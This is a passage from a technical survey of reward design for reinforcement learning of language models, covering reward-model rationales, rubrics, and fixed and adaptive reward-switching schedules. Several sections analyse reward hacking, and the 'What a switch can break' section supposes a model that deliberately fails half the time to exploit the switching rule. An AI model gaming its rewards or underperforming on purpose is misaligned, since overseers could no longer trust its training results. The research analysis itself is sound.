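In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the same response as the annotators. In its rationale, o3 cited the rejected response's excess length and missing product name, and it matched three of the annotators' four points. o3-mini matched none of them. It credited the chosen response for its emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. Across the whole test, the two models' choices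 were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50 percent lower. The highest rationale consistency among the 19 models was only about 0.4.

Rewarding only the verdict made the model's reasons worse. Rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons in which the model praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18 to 62 percent. Wang and colleagues then multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching the annotators' reasons, which raised consistency to 0.37. Rewarding only the reasons failed because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

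The combined reward also produced better verdicts. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult comparisons, accuracy rose from 70.0 to 79.1 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7 to 82.0 percent for a 30-billion-parameter one. A policy trained with the improved 30-billion-parameter reward model scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for a policy trained with the verdict-only version. On hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping margins of error.

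A verdict between two responses is especially easy to get right by luck, since a random choice is correct half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that correct verdicts often came with flawed critiques, while correct answers to MATH500 problems rarely came with invalid reasoning. Its explanation is that a mathematics problem has so many possible answers that bad reasoning rarely reaches the right one. This is plausible, but a language model judged the reasoning and may have missed some errors. The result also may not hold for weaker models, such as the older ones that Uesato and colleagues found reaching correct answers through faulty reasoning.

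A rationale consistency score of 0.25 doesn't mean that three quarters of a reward model's reasons are wrong, because the model may give good reasons that the annotators did not mention. Its written reasons may also not be what determined its verdict. Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but that term usually describes a model that behaves well in training to hide different goals, and their experiments don't test for anything like that.

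Their method is a form of process supervision for the judge. Better reasons from the judge make the policy's score more reliable, but the policy still receives one score for its whole response rather than a score for each step.

### Rubrics

A rubric reward scores a response against a list of criteria instead of relying on a general judgment of which response is better. For the pencil problem, a developer might give 3 points for reaching 43, 2 for explaining why the multiplication comes first and 1 for using words a pupil would know. A language model judges whether the reply meets each criterion. A reply that meets only the first two earns 5 points out of 6, or 0.83.

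This falls between an answer check and a preference reward. It can cover qualities that have no single correct answer, as a preference reward can, but it makes explicit what earns the reward, as an answer check does. The developer can also see why a reply lost points, which a low preference score wouldn't show.

The boundary with preference rewards is blurred. DeepSeek instructed its judge to consider whether each response was helpful, relevant and concise, so the comparisons reflected something like a rubric. But DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model only on the resulting preferences, without the separate judgements of each quality. Nemotron Reward, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes, keeps more of this information by predicting separate scores for qualities such as correctness, coherence and verbosity.

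A rubric can apply to a whole response or to each step, and in the *FaithMed* experiment scoring each step worked better.

Rubrics make the reward more specific, but they also give the policy a list of criteria to exploit. The policy earns no reward for qualities that the developer left out, and it may learn to appear to meet a criterion without meeting it. For example, a judge like o3-mini might rate an advertisement as short enough because it has the heading "Under 100 Characters". But if the length limit is a separate criterion, a program can count the characters, and the developer needs the judge only for criteria that a program can't check.

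## Changing the reward source on a fixed schedule

DeepSeek used preference rewards only near the end of DeepSeek-R1's training, to limit reward hacking. Other developers also plan changes of reward in advance. With two rewards A and B, the reward for a solution y at update t is

R(y, t) = w(t) × A(y) + (1 − w(t)) × B(y)

where w(t) is a weight between 0 and 1. (With more than two rewards, each has its own weight.) Mixing keeps w constant, gradual reweighting changes it a little at each update, and a hard switch changes it from 1 to 0 at once. The table shows the weights of a step reward and an answer check, in that order, during a run of 1,000 updates.

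| Schedule | Update 100 | Update 500 | Update 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in equal parts | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gradual reweighting, linear | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Hard switch at update 300 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |

All the combinations that Palandye and colleagues tested were mixtures.

In GRPO the weights can be misleading, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales the rewards in every group. For example, if the step reward has a weight of only 0.1 and four solutions with step rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 all have wrong answers, their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, the same as if the step reward were the only reward. If the last solution were correct, the advantages would be −0.61, −0.56, −0.56 and 1.73, almost the same as with the answer check alone.

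A mixture of step and answer rewards already does some of what a schedule is supposed to do. The step reward drives the update on problems the policy always fails, and the answer reward drives it on problems the policy sometimes solves. To show that a schedule helps, a developer therefore has to compare it with a mixture as well as with answer rewards alone.

### Step rewards first, or last

The usual argument for a schedule is that training should use step rewards early and switch to outcome rewards once the policy succeeds often enough to learn from them. Rewards that come only at the end of a response can give a weak learning signal, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. The signal is weakest early in training, when the policy rarely succeeds, but step rewards can still distinguish better failures from worse ones. Later, more training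 on step rewards gives the policy more opportunities to exploit errors in the step scores.

How often the policy succeeds at first depends on the problems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero succeeded often enough from the start that a warm-up on step rewards would have helped little.

The step rewards also have to be informative at this stage, which is hard to achieve. An appendix to *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes many failed attempts to design such rewards. The researchers split solutions into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks or special tags. They scored the steps with a language model judge, by matching intermediate values, or by how uncertain the policy was. None of these rewards gave a meaningful signal on either of two datasets with any of three model sizes. The rewards that seemed plausible were also task-specific, and one for linear algebra looked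 quite different from one for logical inference. Better step rewards may exist for these tasks, but a developer can't assume that one will be available for the warm-up.

Errors in step rewards can derail training early as well as late. One PURE run improved on PRM scores alone before it collapsed, but summing the scores made training collapse almost at once, and the weak policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained soon learned to reply with one empty sentence. A policy may therefore be most likely to exploit step rewards when it most needs them. Switching to the answer check afterwards would not repair the damage, because a policy that writes only empty replies always earns 0.

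A step reward that measures progress exactly does not need to be removed, because potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The case for switching depends on the step reward being inaccurate or measuring something other than progress.

A developer can also use the reverse order, starting with an answer check, which is hard to exploit, and introducing a learned reward once the policy solves most of its problems. By then, many groups contain only correct solutions. The answer check gives them all the same reward, but a learned reward could score the clearer ones higher. Keeping the learned-reward stage short also limits the time for reward hacking.

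### From expert steps to final answers

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a reward for resembling an expert. They took about 1,000 difficult problems with solutions by DeepSeek R1 and divided each solution into its numbered steps. The policy receives the problem and the expert's steps up to some point, reasons privately, and then writes the next step. Its reward is

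2M ÷ T

where T is the combined length of the policy's step and the expert's, and M is the length of the passages that match. The private reasoning doesn't affect the score, and an answer in the wrong format earns −1. All the rollouts in a group continue from the same place, so GRPO compares alternative versions of a single step.

This reward measures agreement with an expert, like the teacher's probabilities in on-policy distillation, but it compares only the wording. Suppose the expert's next step in the pencil problem is "60 − 17 = 43". If the reward compares characters, the incorrect step "60 − 17 = 53" would earn 0.92, while the correct step "43 are left" would earn 0.17. Real steps are longer, but a reward with this weakness is worth replacing once the policy can learn from answers.

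The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table shows its average score on four sets of mathematics and science problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Final answers | 24.5 |
| Final answers, starting from partial expert solutions | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the whole expert solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity to each expert step | 27.6 |
| Similarity to each expert step, then final answers | 28.3 |

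Most of the improvement came before the switch. The second stage raised the reported average of 27.6 by 0.7 points. If the 27.6 is a mistake, the gain was 1.4 points, because the individual scores in that row average only 26.9. On the three competition benchmarks, for which Deng and colleagues also averaged 32 attempts at each problem, the second stage added 0.6, 0.1 and 1.5 points.

The prompts changed along with the reward. In the first stage the policy wrote one step of a partly finished solution, and in the second it solved whole problems. A method from earlier work helps separate the effects of the two changes, because it also starts from partial expert solutions but rewards only the final answer. It scored 26.6, 2.1 points better than ordinary training on final answers. Much of the benefit of the first stage may therefore have come from the expert's partial solutions rather than from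 the step reward. None of the runs mixed the two rewards or used them in the reverse order.

### From partial credit to full marks

The most dramatic result for a switch comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which used programming puzzles based on Manufactoria, a game about sorting robots by the coloured tapes they carry. The policy had to write programs in a language the researchers had invented, for example one that accepts only tapes containing a certain sequence of colours. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct could not write a fully correct program in 128 attempts.

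Training with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise produced no improvement, because every attempt scored 0. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 updates, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. A program can pass many tests without solving the puzzle. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test where the tape should be accepted.

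Sun and colleagues then switched the policy trained on partial credit to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 updates, the policy still solved less than 1 percent of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100 percent, a pattern that researchers call grokking.

The number of programs sampled helps explain the long plateau. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs. Even at a success rate of one in 10,000, the policy would write about 35 correct programs in 450 updates, and a single success in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87. The warm-up therefore only had to raise the success rate above zero.

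The switch probably caused the improvement, because the puzzles stayed the same when the reward changed and neither reward worked alone. Both rewards judged the finished program using the same tests and differed only in strictness, so this was not a switch from step rewards to outcome rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that the approach may extend to mathematics, where partial credit is much harder to compute.

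In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) compute a process reward from intermediate conclusions, such as a particular equation, that recur across correct solutions to a problem. They collected correct solutions from several models and had GPT-5.2 extract these conclusions. The training set has 3,870 problems with an average of 7.6 conclusions each. A program searches each rollout for the conclusions, and the fraction it finds is the single process reward for the whole solution.

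They compared training on answers alone with three ways of adding the process reward:

- a linear mixture with a weight of 0.5 on each reward
- the higher of the two rewards
- a hard switch, with only the process reward for the first pass through the data and only the answer check after that.

Taking the higher reward gives a correct solution full marks whichever conclusions it contains. A solution with the wrong answer gets partial credit, but oddly it gets full marks if it contains every conclusion.

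The table shows the accuracy of two Qwen3 base models, trained with GRPO or with the method from *DAPO*.

| Test | Model and algorithm | Answers only | Mixture | Higher reward | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 4B, GRPO | 54.4 | 59.0 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| MATH500 | 4B, DAPO | 58.4 | 60.6 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
| MATH500 | 8B, GRPO | 76.0 | 73.2 | 74.4 | 76.6 |
| MATH500 | 8B, DAPO | 70.6 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
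| GSM8K | 4B, GRPO | 92.1 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 83.0 |
| GSM8K | 4B, DAPO | 92.3 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 93.3 |
| GSM8K | 8B, GRPO | 79.1 | 84.0 | 88.1 | 88.7 |
| GSM8K | 8B, DAPO | 87.1 | 87.0 | 90.6 | 91.2 |

The switch did best in seven of the eight rows. In the other, it lowered GSM8K accuracy from 92.1 to 83.0 percent, although MATH500 accuracy in the same run rose by eight points. GSM8K has over 1,000 problems, so the drop is too large to come from the choice of test problems. But GSM8K scores also varied widely for other reasons. When GRPO rewarded only answers, the larger model scored 13 points below the smaller one. Without repeated runs, it is hard to know whether the switch caused the drop.

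Solution lengths suggest why switching might be better than mixing. On the hardest MATH500 problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 1,761 tokens with 41.8 percent accuracy after DAPO training on answers alone, 5,755 tokens with 46.3 percent after training on the mixture, and 2,659 tokens with 49.3 percent after the switch. A mixture keeps rewarding the model for stating more of the listed conclusions, even in a solution that is already correct. The switch removes that incentive, and the model seems to have kept much of what it learned in the first stage.

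Yan and colleagues provide the best evidence here for a hard switch, because they used the same problems throughout and included a mixture for comparison. They did not test the reverse order. Their process reward came from stronger models' solutions, so the gains over answer rewards reflect that extra information as well as the schedule.

### When to change, and how abruptly

In *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025) compared several schedules for an agent that searches Wikipedia to answer questions. Its main reward measures how closely the answer matches the correct one. A language model also judges the quality of the reasoning and whether the agent has gathered enough information, and a further reward encourages the agent to correct wrong answers. These three auxiliary rewards share a weight that falls during training:

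a(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((t − 0.9T)/10))

where T is the total number of updates. In a run of 500 updates, the weight stays close to 1 for the first 400, then falls from 0.88 at update 430 to 0.12 at update 470. This is technically gradual, but it behaves much like a hard switch near the end of training. (The paper's pseudocode has a different formula, which would keep the weight low throughout, but the description in the text matches this one.)

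He and colleagues compared this late drop with constant weights, a linear decline and a faster early decline. It came first or second on all four benchmarks. Constant weights gave fairly stable results but were not the best. The linear decline did worst, with an average loss of 2.35 points in the share of answers that exactly matched the correct one.

They conclude that a linear decline removes the auxiliary rewards too early. If so, the faster decline should have done at least as badly, but it didn't. The difference is also small relative to the sampling error. Three of the benchmarks had 500 questions and one had 125, so the average for a single model has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of questions alone. The result is a reason not to assume that a linear decline is a safe default, but it isn't enough to rank the schedules.

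Other choices mattered far more in the same experiments. When He and colleagues stopped discarding questions that the policy always or never answered correctly, training collapsed and the average fell by 23 points. But a schedule can determine whether an additional reward helps. In the video-editing experiments described earlier, adding a PRM improved the overall result only when its weight fell during training.

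The most systematic comparison of abrupt and gradual changes comes from robotics. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) first trained simulated robots on the task reward alone, then added rewards for qualities such as smooth movement. Robots trained on all the rewards from the start often earned the added ones without learning the task, for example by barely moving. In one set of manipulation tasks, starting with the task reward alone raised the average success rate from 62.1 to 97.6 percent.

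An instant switch did about as well as a linear or cosine-shaped transition over 50,000 to 200,000 simulation steps, though longer transitions did slightly better. The timing of the switch mattered more. Switching after 250,000 steps did worse than switching after 500,000 or a million, because the robots had not yet learned the task, but it still did better than using the full reward from the start. Freitag and colleagues also tested switches that respond to performance, which are covered in the next section.

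There are several reasons to doubt that language models would behave the same way:

- The robots learned partly from stored experience. After the switch, the software recalculated the rewards for old attempts, so the robots could learn about the new reward from data they already had. GRPO trains mainly on fresh rollouts.
- The second reward contained the first. Freitag and colleagues suggest this as a reason that abrupt changes were safe. A switch from step rewards to an answer check removes the first reward completely.
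- The algorithms used a trained model of future reward, which becomes inaccurate when the reward changes. GRPO has no such model and calculates its advantages afresh for each group, so in this respect an instant switch should be less disruptive for a language model.
- The order was different. The robots began with success at the task and learned the finer points of behaviour later, which is closer to adding preference rewards at the end than to starting with step rewards.

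Such schedules do not always work in robotics and vehicle control either. Freitag and colleagues cite an earlier project on autonomous trucks that added reward terms in three stages and found the approach largely ineffective.

### Changes of reward in released models

The company Zyphra describes a staged pipeline for a released model in the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026). After training on worked examples, the model went through these stages of reinforcement learning:

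| Stage | Updates | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and puzzles | 232 | Program checks the result |
| 400 kinds of puzzle with adjustable difficulty | 400 | Program checks the result |
| Mathematics and code | 848 | Program checks the result |
| Chat and instruction following | 384 | Preference reward model, partly combined with a program |

About four fifths of the updates used only verifiable rewards, and preference rewards came last, as in DeepSeek-R1. Zyphra chose this order to build up reasoning before optimising for preferences. In the instruction-following parts of the last stage, a program first checks whether each response obeys the instructions. Responses that fail get 0, and the reward model scores the rest. Fluent writing therefore can't make up for ignoring an instruction, as it could if Zyphra added the two scores.

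Zyphra published no results for separate stages, so the report does not establish that the order helped. Much of the training setup also changed along with the reward. The prompts moved from mathematics and code to conversation, and the last stage dropped a bonus for short solutions and used the lowest learning rates. To calculate advantages, Zyphra divided each reward's difference from the group mean by the mean in the verifiable stages, and by the standard deviation in the last stage, as GRPO does. The model's best competition results, which used a lot of computation per problem, came from a version saved before the preference stage, so they don't show how that stage affected reasoning.

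Nemotron-Cascade's developers used the opposite order, with preference rewards before verifiable ones, and reported better reasoning. Comparing the two finished models would not show which order is better, because they differ in size, data and almost everything else.

It is hard to keep the data the same when switching from an answer check to a preference reward, because most conversations have no answer to check. Even with a fixed set of problems, switching to the answer check excludes from the update any problems that the policy always fails. A policy that improves after the switch may be benefiting from this narrower selection of problems.

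A developer could test whether the order of the rewards matters by using problems that both can score, such as mathematics questions with a process reward model (PRM) and an answer check. Every run would use the same problems in the same sequence for the same number of updates. One run would switch from the PRM to the answer check halfway through, and another would switch in the opposite direction. A third would give both rewards a weight of 0.5 throughout, so that each reward had the same average weight in all three runs.

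## Choosing the reward source from training progress

A fixed schedule changes the reward at update 300 whether the policy has learned a lot by then or almost nothing. Adaptive switching bases the change on how training is going. Any such method has three parts:

- the candidate sources, which are the rewards it can choose from
- a measurement that the developer takes during training
- a rule that turns the measurement into a choice of reward, or into weights.

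For example, a rule might be to switch from a PRM to an answer check once the policy has solved more than 20 percent of the training problems over the last 20 updates. Rules can be reversible or one-way, and they can apply to the whole run, to a batch or to a single problem.

### What to measure

The success rate is the easiest measurement to get, because the answer check already produces it. Freitag and colleagues used performance as the trigger for switching in some of their simulated robots. But an average doesn't show how successes are spread across problems. A policy with a 50 percent success rate might solve every problem half the time, in which case the answer check works well. Or it might solve half the problems every time and the rest never, in which case the answer check provides no signal.

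The developer can tell these cases apart by the share of groups in which every rollout has the same outcome. With eight rollouts per problem, that share would be under 1 percent for the first policy and 100 percent for the second. The developer should still count groups where every rollout fails separately from groups where every rollout succeeds, because the remedy for failure is partial credit or easier problems, and the remedy for success is harder problems or a reward that measures quality.

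A third option is to track disagreement between step scores and outcomes. In the PURE run that ended in "Thank you." replies, the PRM reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so a rule that compared the two could have stopped the run. Disagreement on a single solution is harder to interpret. A high PRM score on a wrong answer could mean good reasoning with one slip or a mistake that the PRM missed, so the disagreement alone is not enough to decide which source to trust.

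Performance on held-out problems is the measure closest to what the developer wants, but it is slow to measure and noisy. With 500 problems and accuracy near 50 percent, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so a rule triggered by a one-point drop would often be triggered by chance. Using the same problems for many decisions also tunes the run to them, so the developer needs fresh problems for the final test.

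### LASeR

*LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm to choose among several preference reward models during training. Such an algorithm repeatedly picks one option, called an arm, and observes the result, balancing the need to try uncertain options against using the one that has done best so far (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026, *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*).

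In LASeR the arms are four reward models with about 7 billion parameters each. Training repeats these steps:

1. LASeR takes a batch of 16 prompts and averages the policy's internal representations of them into one list of numbers, c.
2. A bandit algorithm called LinUCB gives each reward model k the score c·θ(k) + α√(cᵀA(k)⁻¹c) and picks the highest. The first term predicts how well the model will do on prompts like these. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large if LASeR has rarely used that model on similar prompts.
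3. The policy writes 30 responses to each prompt. The chosen reward model scores them, and LASeR forms ten pairs per prompt, each with a better and a worse response.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.
5. The bandit receives its own reward, which is the negative of the training loss on that batch, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. LASeR uses it to update θ(k) and A(k) for the chosen model.

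The table shows the average accuracy of Llama-3-8B on a commonsense test, a general knowledge test and GSM8K.

| Source of the preferences | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (worked examples only) | 71.83 |
| One reward model, averaged over the four choices | 73.62 |
| Average of all four models' scores | 73.65 |
| A random model for each batch | 74.74 |
| The best single model, known only afterwards | 75.13 |
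| Pairs on which the four models agreed most | 75.41 |
| LASeR | 76.32 |

LASeR scored 2.7 points higher than training with a typical single reward model and 1.2 points higher than training with the best one. It took about half as long as training on averaged scores, because it ran only one reward model on each batch. On everyday chat requests, a GPT-4o judge preferred LASeR's responses 56 percent of the time over those of a policy trained with the top-ranked reward model, and 73 percent of the time over those of one trained on averaged scores.

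Little of this gain seems to come from following the policy's progress. Nguyen and colleagues also froze a bandit trained on chat prompts and used it to choose reward models for a new run on the reasoning tasks. Average accuracy was 76.24 percent, almost the same as with a bandit that kept learning. The gain probably came mainly from matching the reward model to the kind of prompt. On chat requests about mathematics, for example, LASeR used one reward model about half the time, and for creative writing it favoured two others.

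### When an easy preference wins

The bandit's reward has a weakness. The DPO loss on a pair is log(1 + e^−m), where m measures how far training has shifted probability from the worse response to the better one. The loss is 0.69 when m is 0 and approaches zero as m grows.

Suppose one reward model always scores the longer response higher, while another scores the sounder argument higher. Length is easy to learn, so m might reach 3 on the first model's pairs, for a loss of 0.05, but only 0.5 on the second model's pairs, for a loss of 0.47. The bandit would then favour the first model. A low loss shows that the policy learned a preference easily, and a wrong preference can be easier to learn than a right one. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the bandit could favour a reward model built from the same language model as the policy.

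They also tried rewarding the bandit with the accuracy of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Average accuracy was 73.87 percent, compared with 76.24 percent when the reward was based on the loss. This is some evidence that the loss is a practical signal. But the accuracy difference is zero whenever both responses are right or both are wrong, so the alternative may have done worse because it was too coarse.

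*Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (Wu and Lu, 2025) later evaluated the labels themselves, using 2,939 comparisons with known human verdicts. Different methods chose which of four reward models would label each comparison.

| Method of choosing | Correct labels (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 84.48 |
| Bandit rewarded by low loss | 85.68 |
| Best single reward model | 87.65 |
| Router trained on human comparisons | 87.92 |
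| The same router, then updated by the bandit | 88.23 |

Choosing a reward model using only feedback from the loss was just 1.2 points better than choosing at random, and worse than always using the best reward model. Wu and Lu got most of the improvement by training a small model on 50,402 earlier human comparisons to predict which reward model would be right. Adding feedback from the loss corrected a net nine of 2,939 labels.

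Their method, BayesianRouter, is a direct successor to LASeR. It chooses a reward model for each pair instead of each batch, and starts from the router's predictions. It also replaces LinUCB, which they found often settled on a single reward model after a few batches. BayesianRouter keeps a range of plausible values for each reward model's usefulness, draws one value at random from each range, and uses the model with the highest draw. This way, it keeps trying models whose usefulness is still uncertain.

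In Wu and Lu's training runs, LASeR did worse than the strongest single reward model on all five benchmarks, while BayesianRouter did better on all five. Updating BayesianRouter during training added 0.5 to 1.8 points over a router that stayed fixed. But BayesianRouter still uses low loss as the bandit's reward, so it depends on the human comparisons for a good starting point.

LinUCB is also poorly suited to a changing policy. It weights observations from the first and latest batches equally, although a reward model that helped a weak policy may no longer help a strong one. Chen and colleagues' survey describes non-stationary bandits, which allow for rewards that change over time.

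### ChipSeek

LASeR always selects among rewards of the same general kind. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, instead shift weight between quite different goals. Their policy writes Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and software tools check the result in several ways:

- Format: the response has its reasoning and its answer in the required tags.
- Syntax: the code compiles.
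- Function: the circuit passes every test.
- Synthesis: other tools can turn the code into a physical design.
- Efficiency: the design compares well with a reference on power, delay and area.

The weights on format, syntax and synthesis depend on how often the policy already succeeds. At each update s, ChipSeek computes

weight(s) = β × weight(s − 1) + (1 − β) × (1 − success rate in the batch)

where β controls how slowly the weight moves. If 20 percent of the code compiles, the syntax weight drifts towards 0.8. When 95 percent compiles, it drifts towards 0.05. The weight on function stays fixed, so its relative influence grows as the policy masters the basics. Unlike a fixed schedule, the rule is reversible. If the compile rate fell back to 70 percent, the syntax weight would climb towards 0.3.

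GRPO would do part of this by itself, because a group in which all the code compiles gives no syntax advantage. The falling weight matters when a group contains a rare failure. If one of eight rollouts fails to compile, its advantage is −2.65, and a weight of 0.05 reduces that to −0.13.

The synthesis weight behaves differently because ChipSeek runs the checks in order and, to save computing time, gives zero for every check after a failure. So a design can earn the synthesis reward only if it has passed the functional tests. If 30 percent of designs work, at most 30 percent can earn the synthesis reward, and its weight drifts to at least 0.7. For much of training, the synthesis reward is therefore largely a second reward for working circuits.

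Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first-attempt solve rate on a human-written Verilog benchmark rose from 27.8 to 62.2 percent. This increase includes the effect of fine-tuning on 29,127 worked examples before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much the changing reward weights contributed.

Chen and colleagues call the format, syntax and synthesis checks process rewards, but none of them scores individual reasoning steps. The syntax and synthesis checks test only the finished code. The method is therefore better evidence about moving from easy outcome checks to harder ones than about moving from step scores to outcome rewards.

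### Testing rewards on copies of the learner

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) proposed choosing a reward by experiment. The method pauses training at a checkpoint and copies the whole learner, including its policy, its estimates of future reward and its optimiser state. It trains each copy briefly on a different candidate reward, then scores every copy by the same measure of task success. Because the copies start out identical, differences between them come from the rewards or from chance.

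If one reward wins consistently from the first reliable comparison, RHYVE uses it for the whole run. If an early winner later loses consistently to another reward, RHYVE plans a switch. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch.

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to open a cabinet. The first reward gave frequent guidance, and a later one measured the task more faithfully. The table shows the average success score over eight random seeds, at its peak and at the end of training.

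| Training | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Later reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Switch after a warm-up of 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Switch after a warm-up of 100 | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The paper doesn't define the unit of the 50 and the 100. A separate comparison of switch times uses epochs, but an abrupt switch at epoch 50 peaked at only 0.185 in that comparison, so the two 50s may not refer to the same thing.

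Peak results varied widely across seeds, from 0.000 to 0.689 without a warm-up and from 0.033 to 0.655 with a warm-up of 50. The warm-up gave a higher peak for five of the eight seeds. A paired test gave p = 0.305, meaning that if the warm-up made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 30 percent of the time. The warm-up's advantage at the end of training looks more substantial, but eight seeds are few for such variable results.

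Some of the peak advantage may also come from extra computation. When Wu and colleagues gave direct training as many extra steps as the comparisons between copies would take, its peak rose to 0.339, about 70 percent of the way to the warm-up's peak. Its final score stayed at 0.019, so the extra steps did not help the model keep what it had learned.

The comparisons between copies were often unreliable. At checkpoint 500, the earliest tested, no comparison met the standard for a clear winner. At checkpoint 1,500, one reward did best when the copies were trained for 50 or 100 updates and another did best at 400, and all three comparisons met the standard. The best reward for the next 50 updates may not be the best for the next 400. If the warm-up of 50 uses the same unit as these checkpoints, the successful switch came long before the method could have identified it.

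Rules that reacted automatically during training did worse still. Three of them peaked at 0.051, 0.092 and 0.113, below direct training without a switch. Some runs never switched, and others switched too late or to the wrong reward.

Wu and colleagues warn against treating RHYVE as a universal scheduler. The warm-up of 50 raised the peak score from 0.211 to 0.639 with one set of rewards written by a language model, but only from 0.145 to 0.207 with another. With the second set, training without a warm-up did better in a trial on three seeds, but the warm-up had the higher average over all eight. In a ball-balancing task, every method reached the maximum peak score, so the warm-up could not improve it.

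The approach would take a lot of compute for a large reasoning model. Comparing three rewards at four checkpoints for 400 updates each takes 4,800 extra updates, almost half as many as R1-Zero's entire training run. Repeating the comparisons to check their reliability would multiply that number.

### What a switch can break

Two rewards may use very different scales. A sum of step scores might range from 0 to 15 and an answer check from 0 to 1, so the same learning rate could produce much smaller updates after the switch. GRPO avoids this when every rollout in a group has the same reward source, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. ChipSeek standardises each reward separately before adding them. In the cabinet task, rescaling the later reward to match the early one raised the peak of direct training only from 0.215 to 0.235, so scale explains little of the warm-up's benefit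 there.

A switch also makes the critic out of date. This is the trained model of future reward that PPO uses and GRPO lacks. The *RHYVE* experiments tried two remedies. Using the old critic as the potential in potential-based shaping gave a final score of 0.036, compared with 0.163 for a plain switch. The old critic may have been too inaccurate to be a useful potential. Resetting the critic gave a final score of 0.142, with its largest estimates almost 50 times as large as in the plain switch. (That run seems to have switched at epoch 500, because the same figures appear there in the comparison of switch times, so it is not a fair test of resetting alone.)

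A policy can also lose a skill after the reward that taught it is removed, because training no longer corrects a decline in that skill. For example, a policy that learned to check its work under a step reward might stop checking under an answer reward if checking rarely changes the answer. A reversible rule like ChipSeek's can restore the old reward, but only if the developer keeps measuring the old skill.

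The last danger is that the policy exploits the switching rule itself. In ChipSeek, once the weight settles at 1 − μ for a success rate of μ, the average weighted reward is μ(1 − μ), which is highest when half the code compiles. A policy that could plan across updates would therefore gain by failing half the time. GRPO doesn't push the policy towards this, because each update treats the weight as fixed, and with a fixed weight more success always increases the reward. A model that knew the rule and reasoned about its own training could exploit it, though this remains hypothetical.

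A policy is more likely to exploit the switching rule without planning to. If the rule switches rewards when the average PRM score passes 0.9, a policy that learns to raise its score by padding its solutions can trigger the switch before it has learned the mathematics. In LASeR, a reward that the policy can satisfy with a superficial habit produces a low loss, so the bandit chooses that reward more often and strengthens the habit. It is safer to base the switch on a measurement that the current reward does not directly influence, such as accuracy on held-out problems.

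### A rule for each problem

A simpler rule chooses the reward source separately for each problem, so it needs no forecast or set time to switch. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, only the answer check determines the advantages. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the answer check gives them all the same reward, so step scores determine the advantages instead.

The source then changes automatically. A problem usually gets step scores while the policy almost never solves it. It gets the answer check once the policy solves it about half the time, and step scores again once the policy is nearly always right. Different problems in one batch can be at different stages.

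Suppose all four solutions to the pencil problem are wrong, and the score for each is the fraction of its steps before the first error. One solution reads "5 × 12 = 60; 60 − 17 = 53; The answer is 53", so it scores 1/3. The other three have an error in the first step and score 0. GRPO gives the first solution an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others an advantage of −0.58.

These are the same advantages that the group had when one solution was correct, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between solving the problem and failing slightly less badly. The advantage of 1.73 also applies to every token, so the update makes the false line "60 − 17 = 53" more likely. *CoRPO* (2025) identifies this as a general flaw in using GRPO with graded rewards, and argues that a failed solution should never receive a positive advantage. The problem is most common early in training,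 when most attempts fail.

That principle would remove the benefit of partial credit for a whole solution. A better compromise may be to reward only the tokens before the first error, as VPPO does. Leaving out the division also helps, because the failed solution would then have an advantage of 0.25, compared with 0.75 for a lone correct solution.

When all four answers are right, the rule can penalise a solution that reached its answer through faulty reasoning. If three solutions are sound and the fourth is "5 × 12 = 50; 50 − 17 = 43; The answer is 43", the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The faulty solution gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58. But a PRM that outputs decimals might give four equally sound solutions 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, and standardising would turn that meaningless difference into an advantage of 1.73 for the first. The rule therefore needs a minimum score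 gap below which it does nothing.

### Tests of per-problem rules

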